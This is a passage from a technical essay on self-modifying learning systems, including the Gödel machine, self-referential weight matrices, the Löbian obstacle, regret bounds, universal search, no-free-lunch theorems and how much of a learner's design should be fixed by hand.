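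The rewrite can't change the hardware, including the clock and the store that receives inputs. The machine can replace its axioms and even its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better by the old standards. The designer's choices therefore determine the first rewrite and can affect all the later ones, even if none of the original software survives.

Recent coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents use test results instead of proofs. Wang, Piękos and colleagues point out in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the agent with the best current score may not have the most potential to improve itself. The kind of proof Schmidhuber requires would account for that potential, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

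### A weight matrix that changes itself

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large table of numbers, its weight matrix. Designers usually train the matrix by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts each number in the direction that reduces the error, and then leave it fixed. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, built a network layer whose matrix keeps changing itself as it reads its inputs. For an input *x* and a current matrix *W*, one step is:

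*y*, *k*, *q*, *β* = *W*φ(*x*)

*v*_old = *W*φ(*k*) and *v*_new = *W*φ(*q*)

next *W* = *W* + σ(*β*) (*v*_new − *v*_old) ⊗ φ(*k*)

Here φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and σ turns a number into one between 0 and 1. The matrix produces the layer's output *y*, a key *k*, a query *q* and *β*. The key selects which of the matrix's responses to change, the query is used to compute a new value for that response, and *β* determines how far the response moves towards that value. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a table the same size as *W*.

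If φ(*k*) is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, the matrix's response to the key becomes

new response = σ(*β*) × *v*_new + (1 − σ(*β*)) × *v*_old

This is the scheduler's smoothing formula with σ(*β*) in place of *a*. In the scheduler, *a* and the next run length come from outside the formula, whereas here the matrix produces both the step size and the value to move towards, and each update affects how it produces them next time. Irie and colleagues used a version with four step sizes, one for each part of the matrix.

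The system changes itself while it runs, but the update formula stays fixed, as does the rest of the network once training is over. The starting matrix is also trained by gradient descent, a conventional learning procedure. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which uses the same kind of matrix to learn how to learn a series of tasks, describes the starting matrix as encoding the "seed" algorithm for self-modification.

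Irie and colleagues compared their network with DeltaNet, in which one matrix stays fixed after training and updates a second one. This comparison comes close to testing whether making the improver changeable helps. The networks had to tell five kinds of image apart after seeing a few labelled examples of each. In the last two rows, the images switched from one collection to the other without warning.

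| Test | DeltaNet, per cent correct | Self-referential matrix, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters, one example of each | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Photographs, one example of each | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Photographs, five examples of each | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| Characters, before the switch | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| Photographs, after the switch | 50.4 | 53.3 |

The self-referential matrix did no better overall on a single kind of task, and about 3 percentage points better after the switch. Its supporters would predict this, since an improver that can change should help most when the task changes. But the gain is small, and training had included switches between the same two collections, which makes this kind of change easier to handle than the changes that worry Liu and van der Schaar.

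### Dropping the separate optimiser

Louis Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, ask whether such a network could do without gradient descent. They first show that a network can rewrite all of its weights only if it uses some numbers more than once. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 1,024 weights but produces only 32 numbers at a time. The multiplication in the update formula solves this by combining two short lists of numbers into a full table, with an entry for every weight.

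They also show that self-modification doesn't, by itself, let a network do anything new. A large enough network with fixed weights and a memory can produce exactly the same outputs by storing the self-modifying network's weights in its memory and computing how that network would change them. If a designer is going to train the starting values anyway, the self-modifying network can't represent anything more, though it may be easier to train. The difference matters when nobody trains the starting values, because the network with fixed weights then has no way of getting good ones.

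Their method, *fitness monotonic execution*, works as follows:

1. Start with a network whose weights are random, and let it act for 1,000 steps. It changes its own weights as it goes.
2. Record how much reward it collected, and add the changed network to a pool.
3. Pick a network from the pool, favouring those with more reward, and let it run and change itself in turn.
4. Repeat this indefinitely.

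The method gives better networks more computing time instead of using an outside procedure to calculate how their weights should change. A network that tends to improve itself will leave better descendants in the pool, so the method can favour good ways of changing as well as good behaviour.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared self-modification with hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result. The first task was a choice between two options, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. Self-modification found the right option after about 40 rounds, and hill climbing did just as well. In the second task, the network had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Self-modification learned this faster, although Kirsch and Schmidhuber had tuned the noise for hill climbing. When they swapped the two options in the first task at random times, the networks learned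 to switch, as long as they received the reward as an input.

The pole result is the most interesting, because a fixed way of changing the weights did worse than one that could itself change. But it comes from five runs on one simple task, and the networks balanced the pole for only about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber call their experiments minimal and leave open whether their method counts as a simple meta-optimiser. The network now contains the improver, but they wrote by hand the rule used to evaluate networks and assign computing time.

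### What the loop leaves in place

Each of the four methods lets the improver change, and each still has a fixed base:

| Method | What the system can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Success-story algorithm, self-modifying version | The probability of each instruction, including those that change probabilities, and the time of the next checkpoint | The instructions, the size of each change, the rule for undoing changes, the reward and the clock |
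| Gödel machine | All of its software, including the axioms, the utility function and the proof searcher | The hardware, including the clock and the input store |
| Self-referential weight matrix | The whole matrix, while it runs | The update formula and the rest of the trained network |
| Fitness monotonic execution | All the weights | The layout of the network, the update formula, the reward and the selection rule |

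A loop can remove the top level, but something still has to run the loop and give the system a starting state, which it can't choose for itself. The success-story learner starts with equal probabilities, the Gödel machine with a designer's axioms, the weight matrix with values from gradient descent, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber's networks with random weights.

Liu and van der Schaar accept that people set up every agent. They ask whether the agent or an outside mechanism makes the decisions while the agent is learning. The original argument was that nothing in the improver should be fixed, because a fixed improver always limits the system. Their distinction is reasonable, but it supports only fixing less of the improver, which raises the question of which parts to fix. Kirsch likewise treats the task as minimising the assumptions that people build in.

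The starting state is probably the less serious of the two remainders, because a system can sometimes move away from it. The scheduler ended up with the same window from either starting point. The part that runs the loop always remains, but it may not limit the system much. An ordinary processor has a fixed set of instructions but can run any program that fits in its memory. Similarly, in Kirsch and Schmidhuber's result about networks with memory, the fixed weights can carry out any self-modification that the other network could make.

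So the first step of the argument is too strong. A method as narrow as Chow's does limit what it improves, but a fixed part that can run any program allows far more changes, and mainly affects which ones the system tries first and how long they take. Those effects can be decisive in practice, as the three-million-year proof search suggests. These problems give a designer a reason to avoid narrow improvers, but they don't show that every fixed improver is a mistake.

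### The Löbian obstacle

A system that requires proof before it changes itself faces a further problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* frames the question as how an agent can trust its successors, and their successors, to keep goals like its own.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't predict what the successor will do, since the point of building it is that it will find actions the first agent would miss. So the first agent tries to reason in general terms:

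1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The problem is the second step, which the agent has to prove in T. Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T also proves S. So to prove the second step for every possible action, T would have to prove that every action is safe. If some actions are plainly unsafe, T would be inconsistent. The agent can trust a proof once it has checked it, but it can't establish in advance that all of T's proofs about safety are correct.

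The agent can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker system. For example, it might use T plus an axiom stating that everything T proves is true, and build a successor that uses only T. But the successor faces the same problem when it builds its own successor. An agent that starts with three such axioms stacked on top of T can approve three generations this way, but each generation can prove less than the one before, even though the system is supposed to be improving.

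Schmidhuber's optimality theorem doesn't remove the difficulty, because it applies only after the Gödel machine has found its proof. The machine can still justify a rewrite that makes part of its software faster and provably gives the same outputs, because this doesn't require trusting any new reasoning. Replacing the proof searcher with one that will find different proofs is harder to justify. The natural argument is that the new searcher will also make only changes it has proved to be good, but this depends on the step that Löb's theorem blocks. The machine may still find another proof that the replacement is good.

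Later work has mostly replaced proof with probability. Logical induction, the method Demski pointed to, gives an agent a kind of trust in its later self. Roughly, in the long run, if the agent learns that its later self will give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90 per cent or more. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent never claims that its later self is always right.

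*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* argues that when an agent has to predict its own later choices, an error in those predictions adds the same amount to the final result and doesn't grow along the way. If the error is small for every self-modification the agent could make, no self-modification can look much better to it than leaving itself alone. The agent still has to reduce the error by learning, and the argument doesn't guarantee that it will.

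In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat self-trust as one of several problems for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world, so it can't contain every detail. A successor cleverer than the agent is especially hard to model, because an agent that could work out all its successor's decisions would have little need to build it.

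How much the obstacle matters depends on what one wants from a self-modifying system. People make plans that rely on their own future judgement without proving that it will be sound. The other three methods in this section also avoid the blocked step, because they judge changes by their results. Without a proof, they can't be certain that a change is safe, and may keep one that does harm later. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for a system whose mistakes are easy to undo, such as a scheduler. Where a single bad rewrite could be irreversible, a designer has more reason to want a proof. One way to get it is to keep the top-level reasoning fixed and let only the levels below it change, so that the system never has to approve a new way of reasoning. The fixed part then has to be general enough not to limit the rest.

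## The case for a small general core with a proved guarantee

The fixed part could be a small learning algorithm that assumes as little as possible about the task. A person would prove once that the algorithm learns well, and the system would then use it to learn everything else, including better ways of learning.

### What a regret bound promises

The proof is usually a regret bound. A learner's *regret* is how much worse it has done than the best choice in a stated comparison class:

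regret after *T* steps = total reward of the best choice in the class − total reward of the learner

A regret bound is a theorem that regret over *T* steps stays below some limit in every environment of a stated kind. The limit normally grows more slowly than *T*, so the regret per step shrinks towards zero.

The scheduler's three forecasters can serve as a comparison class. Instead of picking the one with the best recent record, the scheduler could average their forecasts, giving each a weight that falls exponentially as its total error grows. Suppose no forecast is ever wrong by more than 20 units. If the designer sets the rate at which the weights fall to suit *T*, a standard theorem limits the extra error, compared with the best of the three, to 20 × √(*T* ln 3 / 2):

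| Runs | Most extra error in total | Most extra error per run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 148 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,482 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 14,823 | 0.015 |

The guarantee holds for any sequence of run lengths, even one chosen to mislead the scheduler, and there is no window to choose. But the theorem only compares the scheduler with the best single value of *a* among the three. At the first run of 13, all three forecasts were too low, so any average of them would have been too low as well.

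Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of intelligent agents, has built a research programme around guarantees of this kind. Her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), points out that an agent can do well on average across many possible worlds and still do badly in the only one it encounters. A regret bound, by contrast, covers each world in the class separately. Kosoy also sees a hint of some such guarantee in humans, who evolved to gather berries and run from lions but can design rockets. This is suggestive at best, since nobody can yet state what the guarantee would be.

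No algorithm can guarantee low regret in every environment. Suppose an agent faces two buttons, one leading to permanent reward and the other to permanent failure, with nothing to indicate which is which. Its first press decides the outcome before it can learn anything. Most regret bounds therefore assume that the environment has no such traps or that it regularly resets. Two other guarantees depend on the agent having someone to ask for help. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound without either assumption by letting the agent occasionally hand a decision to an outside advisor. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, proved that, in their setting, any algorithm that avoids irreparable errors by asking for help also has regret that grows more slowly than *T*.

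Even without traps, a world with a short description can take a long time to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of a terminal that gives reward only after the agent enters the right password. A 20-bit password adds only about 20 bits to the description of the terminal, but an agent that tries passwords one by one needs about half a million attempts on average. So no theorem can prove that an agent will quickly learn every world with a short description.

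### A fixed core with a computer attached

In 2019 Kosoy proposed a design called *Turing reinforcement learning*. (Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards which actions to take.) The agent has a *core*, which is a learning algorithm that never changes. It also has an *envelope*, which is a computer on which the core can run any program for a limited time. The core treats the computer as part of its environment, but starts with more prior information about it than about the rest, such as the fact that running the same program twice gives the same answer. Running a program is an action and its output is an observation, so the core can learn which programs are worth running, and when, in the same way as it learns anything else.

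Kosoy described this design in a reply to nostalgebraist's parable and identified the core with his boundary. She argued that the core needs no further level above it because its regret bound justifies it. The agent also doesn't need a separate rule for how long to think, since it learns from experience which computations are worth doing.

No agent can hold a complete model of the world it lives in, so Kosoy uses *incomplete models*, which describe some regularity and leave everything else open. An example is "Jobs from this program take between 3 and 5 units." *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a framework for regret bounds with such models. Each model maps a decision to a set of probability distributions over outcomes, and the environment can pick any distribution in the set, even adversarially, in response to what has happened so far.

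The core can also use the computer to make up for a shortage of experience. Suppose a short program predicts run lengths correctly but takes an hour each time, while a much longer program gives the same predictions in a second. The core can learn from a few jobs that the short program is right, because a short program is a simple hypothesis, but the predictions arrive too late to use. The core would need far more jobs to learn directly that the long program is right. With the envelope, it can compare the two programs while the machine is idle, learn that they agree, and then use the fast one. Running a program seldom does lasting harm, so the core can experiment on the computer even if the outside world has traps.

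### Recursive metalearning

An agent of this kind might learn a fact about programs without getting any better at learning. Kosoy later proposed a definition that rules this out, which she called *recursive metalearning*. In outline:

1. The agent has a class of hypotheses about what programs output, and each hypothesis has a complexity. One hypothesis might be that a certain program's outputs follow a repeating pattern of at most 1,000 items.
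2. Each hypothesis comes with a prior, a set of starting probabilities, over more detailed versions of it. In the example, the detailed versions are the possible patterns.
3. Some program represents this prior, so the agent can have beliefs about the prior in the same way as it has beliefs about other programs' outputs.
4. For any program that represents a belief, one can construct the hypothesis "the belief that this program represents is true". The agent can consider this hypothesis before it has worked out what the belief is.
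5. The class must contain the hypothesis that step 4 produces from the prior in step 2, and this new hypothesis must not be much more complex than the original one.
6. The agent must satisfy a good enough regret bound for the whole class.

Step 4 is circular, because the belief is about the outputs of programs and a program's output determines the belief. Kosoy resolves this with Kakutani's theorem, which guarantees that a fixed point exists. Here, the fixed point is a belief that agrees with what it implies about itself.

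In the example, an agent could learn that the outputs repeat and still keep examining them one at a time, but the definition also requires it to use the discovery. Since the pattern has at most 1,000 items, 2,000 consecutive outputs are enough to predict the rest. The regret bound in step 6 also covers the new hypothesis from step 5, so the agent must eventually do about as well as if it had started with the better prior.

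The new hypothesis belongs to the same class as the old one, so it has its own prior and the same steps apply to it. The levels of learning therefore appear among the agent's hypotheses, while the algorithm that learns them stays the same. The guarantee may weaken at higher levels, because Kosoy allows complexity to grow at each step, for instance as a polynomial, and agents generally need more experience to learn more complex hypotheses. If complexity doubled each time, a 10-bit hypothesis would lead to one of 10,240 bits after ten steps.

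Kosoy has a good account of what would justify a core, but most of it is still a sketch, and nobody yet has a core of this kind with a proved guarantee. Researchers have proved regret bounds for some small environments without traps, for some incomplete models and for agents that can ask for help. Kakutani's theorem shows that the fixed point exists. But Kosoy's definition doesn't specify how good a bound must be, and she gave no algorithm that satisfies the definition. She also hadn't worked out how a bound for the core would lead to a stronger one for the core and computer together. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open which hypotheses about programs are rich enough to be useful and still quick enough to learn. It also notes that when traps are possible, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method.

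### Universal search and its language

An older method does come with a complete theorem. The computer scientist Leonid Levin designed *universal search* for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The search runs all possible programs side by side, checks whatever they output and stops at the first correct solution. A program of length *l* bits gets a share 2^(−*l*) of the time. (These shares add up to no more than 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another.) If some program of length *l* finds a solution in *t* steps, the search finishes within about

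2^*l* × *t* steps

The search takes only a few lines of code, requires only that solutions to the problem can be checked, and solves it within a constant factor of the time the fastest program would take. The Gödel machine's initial proof searcher divides its time in much the same way.

The constant depends heavily on program length. For two programs that each need 1,000 steps:

| Length in bits | Share of the time | Steps before the search completes it |
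|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024,000 |

Now suppose the designer changes the programming language so that the second program takes 3 bits instead of 10. The program does what it did before, but the search completes it 128 times sooner. The other programs lose little, because the designer can put a 1 in front of every old program and use the code 000 for the favoured one. Every old program is then one bit longer, so it gets half its former share.

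A programming language therefore ranks all possible programs before the search is given any problem. The theorem holds for every language that can express all programs, so it doesn't help the designer choose one. Even a core that looks general depends on this choice, which can determine whether the search takes a second or longer than its users will live.

Designers who use universal search often restrict the language to programs that suit the problem or give promising programs more time. A system can also learn to make some of these choices itself, as the maze program of Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering did, though people still chose that program's starting probabilities.

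Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of universal agents, reduced the huge factor to 5. His algorithm searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast, and runs the best program it has found. It takes at most about 5 times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus additional time that includes finding the proof. That search may again take longer than anyone can wait, and its length depends on the language in which the proofs are written.

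### The search for a natural machine

The standard theory gives no grounds for preferring one language, or equivalently one universal computer, to another. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller shows how much the choice can matter, using two universal computers and a string of a million random bits. The first computer is an ordinary, simple one, and a random program makes it print the string with probability about 1 in 2^1,000,000. The second prints the string whenever its input is 0, and if the input starts with 1, it passes the rest to the first computer. A random program therefore makes the second computer print the string more than half the time.

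Müller noticed that the odd computer can imitate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, whereas the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the odd one. He used this difference to look for a natural weighting of computers. He considered feeding random bits to any universal computer, so that it would begin to imitate another, then another. If the share of time this random walk spent at each computer approached a fixed value, whatever the starting point, that share would measure how natural the computer was.

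He proved that the walk over all universal computers never settles down, because it can forever follow a sequence of computers in which each almost always imitates the next. The walk settles down over some smaller sets of computers, but someone has to choose the set. If it settles down over one set, it also settles down over any set obtained from that one by renaming all the outputs.

Müller thinks that every other attempt must fail too, because of the renaming problem. For example, a string of bits describing a box of gas can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first. The two descriptions may differ in complexity, and nothing in the gas favours either order. This argument is persuasive but does not prove that all possible attempts fail. However, no one has an accepted natural computer to offer as a counterexample.

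### When a bad choice never washes out

For pure prediction, switching from one universal computer to another changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant, at least for sequences that some program can generate. This is because a program for one universal computer can run on any other by adding a translator of fixed length.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that nothing similar holds for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a program could produce, gives the ones with shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. For any fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter constructed a universal computer that makes all actions look equally good to AIXI for its whole life. They then constructed a worse case, the *dogmatic prior*:

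1. Choose any policy that a program can carry out, such as "always play the first slot machine".
2. Imagine an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once it does anything else.
3. Give this environment about 99 per cent of the weight, and share out the remaining 1 per cent in the usual way.

The agent believes there is only a 1 per cent chance that the punishment isn't real. If the best possible outcome is worth 1, it expects less than 0.01 from departing from the policy, so it follows the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Obeying produces no evidence about the punishment, so the agent stays 99 per cent sure that it is real. If the first slot machine pays 2 per cent of the time and a second always pays, the agent can keep playing the first forever.

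The translator that runs ordinary programs on this computer is only about 7 bits long. A 7-bit difference would hardly affect a predictor, but it stops the agent from ever finding the better machine. Requiring a short translator to some standard computer is therefore a weak safeguard, and Leike and Hutter note that someone would still have to choose the standard.

This example is also the best argument for requiring a regret bound. An agent that never tries the second slot machine loses an average of 0.98 per play compared with the best choice, so its regret grows in proportion to *T* and it fails any useful bound. AIXI's definition allows this dogmatic case because it requires only that the agent be optimal on average under its own prior. A regret bound excludes the case, provided that the comparison class has no traps. The bound may still be larger for hypotheses that are more complex in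 the chosen language, so the designer's choice of language affects how long the agent takes to learn, but it can't prevent learning altogether.

The usual remedy for AIXI is to make it explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts as if it were true. This makes the agent try things that its prior discourages. But exploring is dangerous if some of the threats are real. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that approaches the best possible performance on average, whichever computer the designer picks, but to do so it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful. It can also meet that standard of performance by falling into a trap, since almost any behaviour is optimal for an agent that can't get out.

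### When the constant fades

Defenders of general cores reply that a poor language does only finite harm, which matters less as data accumulates. This is right for prediction. If a poor choice causes 1,000 extra mistakes, it spoils half of the first 2,000 predictions but only one in a thousand of the first million. Müller accepts that the constants hardly matter for long strings but adds that work on artificial intelligence often deals with short ones.

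In universal search, the constant multiplies the running time, so it doesn't become negligible as the problems get harder unless the system keeps the program it finds and that program also solves later problems. Finding the 10-bit program takes 1,024,000 steps instead of 8,000, but if the program then solves 10,000 problems at 1,000 steps each, the search adds only about 10 per cent to the total. For a 60-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, the search could take more than 36,000 years, even at a billion steps per second.

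For agents that act, the defence also requires that mistakes be reversible and that the agent keep learning about options it doesn't currently prefer. Leike and Hutter mention that the influence of AIXI's prior fades in one large class of environments, where the agent can always get back to where it was, provided it also looks further and further ahead.

Forecasting run lengths meets these conditions fairly well. A bad forecast delays a few jobs, and the scheduler gets the true run length whichever forecaster it used. A bandit method, by contrast, gets only the result of the option it tried, so it must use some runs to explore. The remaining difficulty is that the guarantee is weak over short periods. If the kind of job changes every 100 runs, a scheduler that starts afresh after each change never gets past the first row of the regret table, where the guarantee still allows 1.5 units of extra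 error per run. A designer who knows how long the jobs will take can avoid most of that error by building that knowledge into the scheduler.

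## The case for fixing concrete decisions by hand

Suppose a scheduler runs two jobs of 3 units, then a backup of 24 units, and repeats this cycle all day. Exponential smoothing with *a* at 1/2 settles into forecasts of 15 and 9 for the short jobs and 6 for the backup, so the longest job always gets the lowest forecast. More data won't help, because the formula can't represent a cycle. A designer who knows about the backup can write the rule "every third job takes 24 units and the others take 3", which makes every forecast correct.

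On this view, much of the fixed base should be specific choices like that one. A general mechanism might eventually find the cycle, but it would use data and computing time to discover what someone already knew.

A designer's knowledge can help even when it is only roughly right. Suppose the run lengths of a new program vary around their average with a standard deviation of 6 units. If the scheduler estimates the average from *n* runs, the expected squared error of its estimate is 36/*n*. A designer's guess that is off by 2 units has a squared error of 4, so the learned estimate does better only after the ninth run, and never does if users replace the program every eight runs. The scheduler could also start from the guess and adjust it as runs come in, which usually works better than either method alone, but then someone has to choose how fast it adjusts.

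### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Both schedulers have an inductive bias, or a built-in preference among hypotheses. The smoothing formula favours forecasts close to the last few runs, and the handwritten rule allows only one cycle. The best-known results on why learners need a bias are the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert proved for learning in the 1990s and he and William Macready extended to search.

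A small case shows how they work. Four programs each take either a short or a long time, which allows 16 combinations. A scheduler has seen three of them run and has to predict the fourth. Its observations always leave two possible combinations, one in which the fourth program is short and one in which it is long. If all 16 combinations are equally likely, every method of prediction, including the backwards reasoning of Yudkowsky's imaginary minds, is right half the time.

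The theorems give every combination equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the first three programs carry no information about the fourth. Under that assumption a handwritten rule is also right only half the time, so the theorems don't imply that a designer should always tailor a learner to its task. Nor do they imply that general-purpose learning can't work. In real systems, programs from the same user often take similar times, and a learner that assumes so will beat one that assumes the opposite. The theorems are also consistent with regret bounds, which only compare a learner with the best choice in its class, because here every choice does equally badly on average.

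The theorems still apply if we add a level. A system that tries several biases on old jobs and keeps the most accurate one is also a method of prediction, so in the example it too is right half the time. Choosing a bias this way helps only if the biases that worked on old jobs tend to work on new ones, which is another assumption about the world. Every fixed base therefore has to contain some assumption about the world, but the theorems don't determine how specific it should be.

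### The price of leaving a choice open

The case for fixing decisions by hand depends partly on how much a system loses without information its designer could have given it. Carmon and Hinder (2024), in *The Price of Adaptivity in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, calculated this loss for one family of problems. An algorithm has to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function from *T* random samples, each of which gives a noisy reading of the slope. If it knows the distance *R* from its starting point to the lowest point and a limit *L* on how steep the samples are, it can use a step size of *R*/(*L*√*T*). Its error, meaning how far above the minimum it ends up, is then at most about *LR*/√*T* on average, and no algorithm can guarantee much better.

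If the designer gets the step size wrong by a factor of *c*, the standard guarantee becomes

error ≤ (*LR*/√*T*) × (*c* + 1/*c*)/2

A step twice as large as it should be raises this limit by only a quarter, but one 100 times too large raises it 50-fold.

Carmon and Hinder compare an algorithm that has to cope with many possible values of *R* and *L* with one designed for the right values:

price of adaptivity = largest value, over all the possible *R* and *L*, of (worst error of the adaptive algorithm) / (worst error of the best algorithm for that *R* and *L*)

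A price of 1 means that not knowing the values does no harm. Let ρ be the ratio between the largest and smallest possible values of *R*, and let ℓ be the same ratio for *L*. Apart from constant factors, the prices are:

| What the algorithm doesn't know | Price |
|---|---|
| *L* only | 1 |
| *R* only, judged by average error | √(log ρ) |
| *R* only, judged by median error | at least √(log log ρ) |
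| Both, if no sample is ever steeper than *L* | at least the smaller of ρ and ℓ, divided by √*T* |
| Both, if *L* limits only the average squared slope | at least the smaller of ρ and ℓ |

The price never needs to exceed about √*T*, because an algorithm can achieve that by ignoring the samples and returning its starting point.

If only *R* is uncertain, by a factor of a million, the worst-case error grows by a factor of about 3.7, again ignoring constants. A bad guess could do much more harm, so a designer who is unsure of *R* has little reason to fix it. If *R* and *L* are both uncertain by a factor of 1,000 and there are 10,000 samples, the error grows by a factor of at least about 10 when no sample is steeper than *L*. When rare samples can be much steeper, the factor is about 100, which is √*T*, so in the worst case the algorithm does no better than if it had ignored the data.

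The proof for the last two rows uses a pair of problems. In the first, every sample points towards a distant minimum. In the second, nearly all the samples look the same as in the first, but about one in *T* is steep enough to put the minimum at the starting point. More than a third of the time, *T* samples include none of the steep ones, and the algorithm then can't distinguish the two problems. Whether it moves or stays, it does badly on one of them. Giving the algorithm an upper bound on the distance to the minimum would remove the difficulty.

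These results support fixing only some decisions by hand. When both values are unknown and rare steep samples are possible, an algorithm can become robust to one value only by becoming sensitive to the other, so the designer should try to determine at least one. The theorems cover worst cases in bowl-shaped problems, and training a neural network is not such a problem. They also compare the adaptive algorithm with one whose designer knew the true values, and a human guess may be less accurate.

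### Learning a bias from many tasks

A designer who doesn't know the right bias can try to have the system learn it. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out how much data this takes. In his model, a bias is a *hypothesis space*, the set of rules from which a learner chooses. For a single task, the ideal space would contain only the right rule, so finding that space would be the same as learning the task. Learning a bias becomes a separate problem when the system faces many related tasks, such as forecasting for different machines, and must find a space that will also suit machines it hasn't seen.

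The model works like this:

1. Someone supplies a family of hypothesis spaces.
2. The system receives *n* tasks, drawn at random from an environment of related tasks, with *m* examples of each.
3. For each space, the system finds the rule that makes the smallest error on each task, and averages these errors over the tasks.
4. It keeps the space with the lowest average and uses it to learn new tasks from the same environment.

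Baxter proves that if *n* and *m* are large enough, a space that contains good rules for the training tasks will very probably contain good rules for most new ones. He applies this to a neural network in which *W* weights turn the raw input into *k* features, and each task then combines the features using a few weights of its own. Leaving out constants and the effect of the accuracy required, the following amounts of data are enough:

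tasks: *W*

examples of each task: *k* + *W*/*n*

Once the system has learned the features, a new task takes only about *k* examples. With 10,000 weights and 10 features, the numbers are:

| Training tasks | Examples of each | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 110,000 |

Sharing the features makes each task much easier to learn, even with only 100 tasks. But only the last row has enough tasks for the guarantee about new tasks to apply, and few designers have records from 10,000 machines.

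The guarantee may require far more tasks than a system needs in practice. Baxter couldn't prove that so many are necessary. He describes an experiment in which features learned from 400 Japanese characters also worked for about 2,600 others, although the features had several hundred thousand weights. But the guarantee covers only the average error over new tasks. If the best rules in the space have an average error of 2 per cent, as many as one task in ten could have an error of 20 per cent or more. In *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, an overview of this work, Baxter adds that little can be learned from his models about systems that learn from rewards, because the models assume that someone supplies the right answers during training.

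The family of spaces in step 1 belongs to the fixed base. Baxter calls the choice of family the learner's "hyper-bias". No amount of data will help if the family contains no good space, and the system can't narrow anything down if the family contains only the space of all possible rules. Baxter thinks choosing a family is often far easier than choosing a single space, though he admits that it may look like exchanging one hard problem for another. A designer may not know which features matter but still be confident that a small set of them exists, in which case a neural network can look for them. This is a good argument for making the fixed choices vaguer as one moves up a level, if there are enough related tasks to learn from.

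### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gives the best-known argument against building in human knowledge. He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation have ultimately been the most effective, by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available within slightly more time than a typical project takes. Yet most researchers have worked as though their computing power would stay the same, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. In chess, for example, researchers put great effort into encoding how strong players think, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search.

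The rule about the backup has this weakness on a small scale. If an administrator moves the backup to every fourth job, the rule is wrong until someone rewrites it, whereas a learner that could represent cycles of any length would recover. Sutton's argument is weaker when data is scarce, because cheaper computation doesn't give a learner with eight runs of a program any more runs to learn from.

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) extends the argument to the learning algorithm itself. Clune contrasts the "manual AI approach", in which researchers invent the parts of an intelligent system and then combine them, with an algorithm that produces such a system by itself. That algorithm would learn the architecture and the learning algorithm, and generate the training environments. In support, he points to the trend in machine learning for learned solutions to replace hand-designed ones, and to Darwinian evolution,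 which shows that a simple process can produce human intelligence. He thinks either approach could succeed first and that both are worth pursuing. But evolution took billions of years, so it offers little reassurance about how much computation such an algorithm would need.

### Writing the learner and learning the content

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) predicts that on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities), developers will keep writing learning algorithms by hand and let those algorithms learn everything else. He says he doesn't know whether this approach would be safer.

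Byrnes thinks writing learning algorithms by hand is compatible with *The Bitter Lesson*. He reads it as a warning against hand-coding facts about the world, such as the value of a queen in chess, and notes that people wrote every learning algorithm it cites as a success. He thinks automatic design generally works best for programs that run quickly enough for a search to try them millions of times and are too complicated for people to write. A program that labels photographs meets both conditions. Learning algorithms meet neither, in his view, because they can take weeks to run on a supercomputer and rest on a few simple principles, such as that things seen before are likely to turn up again.

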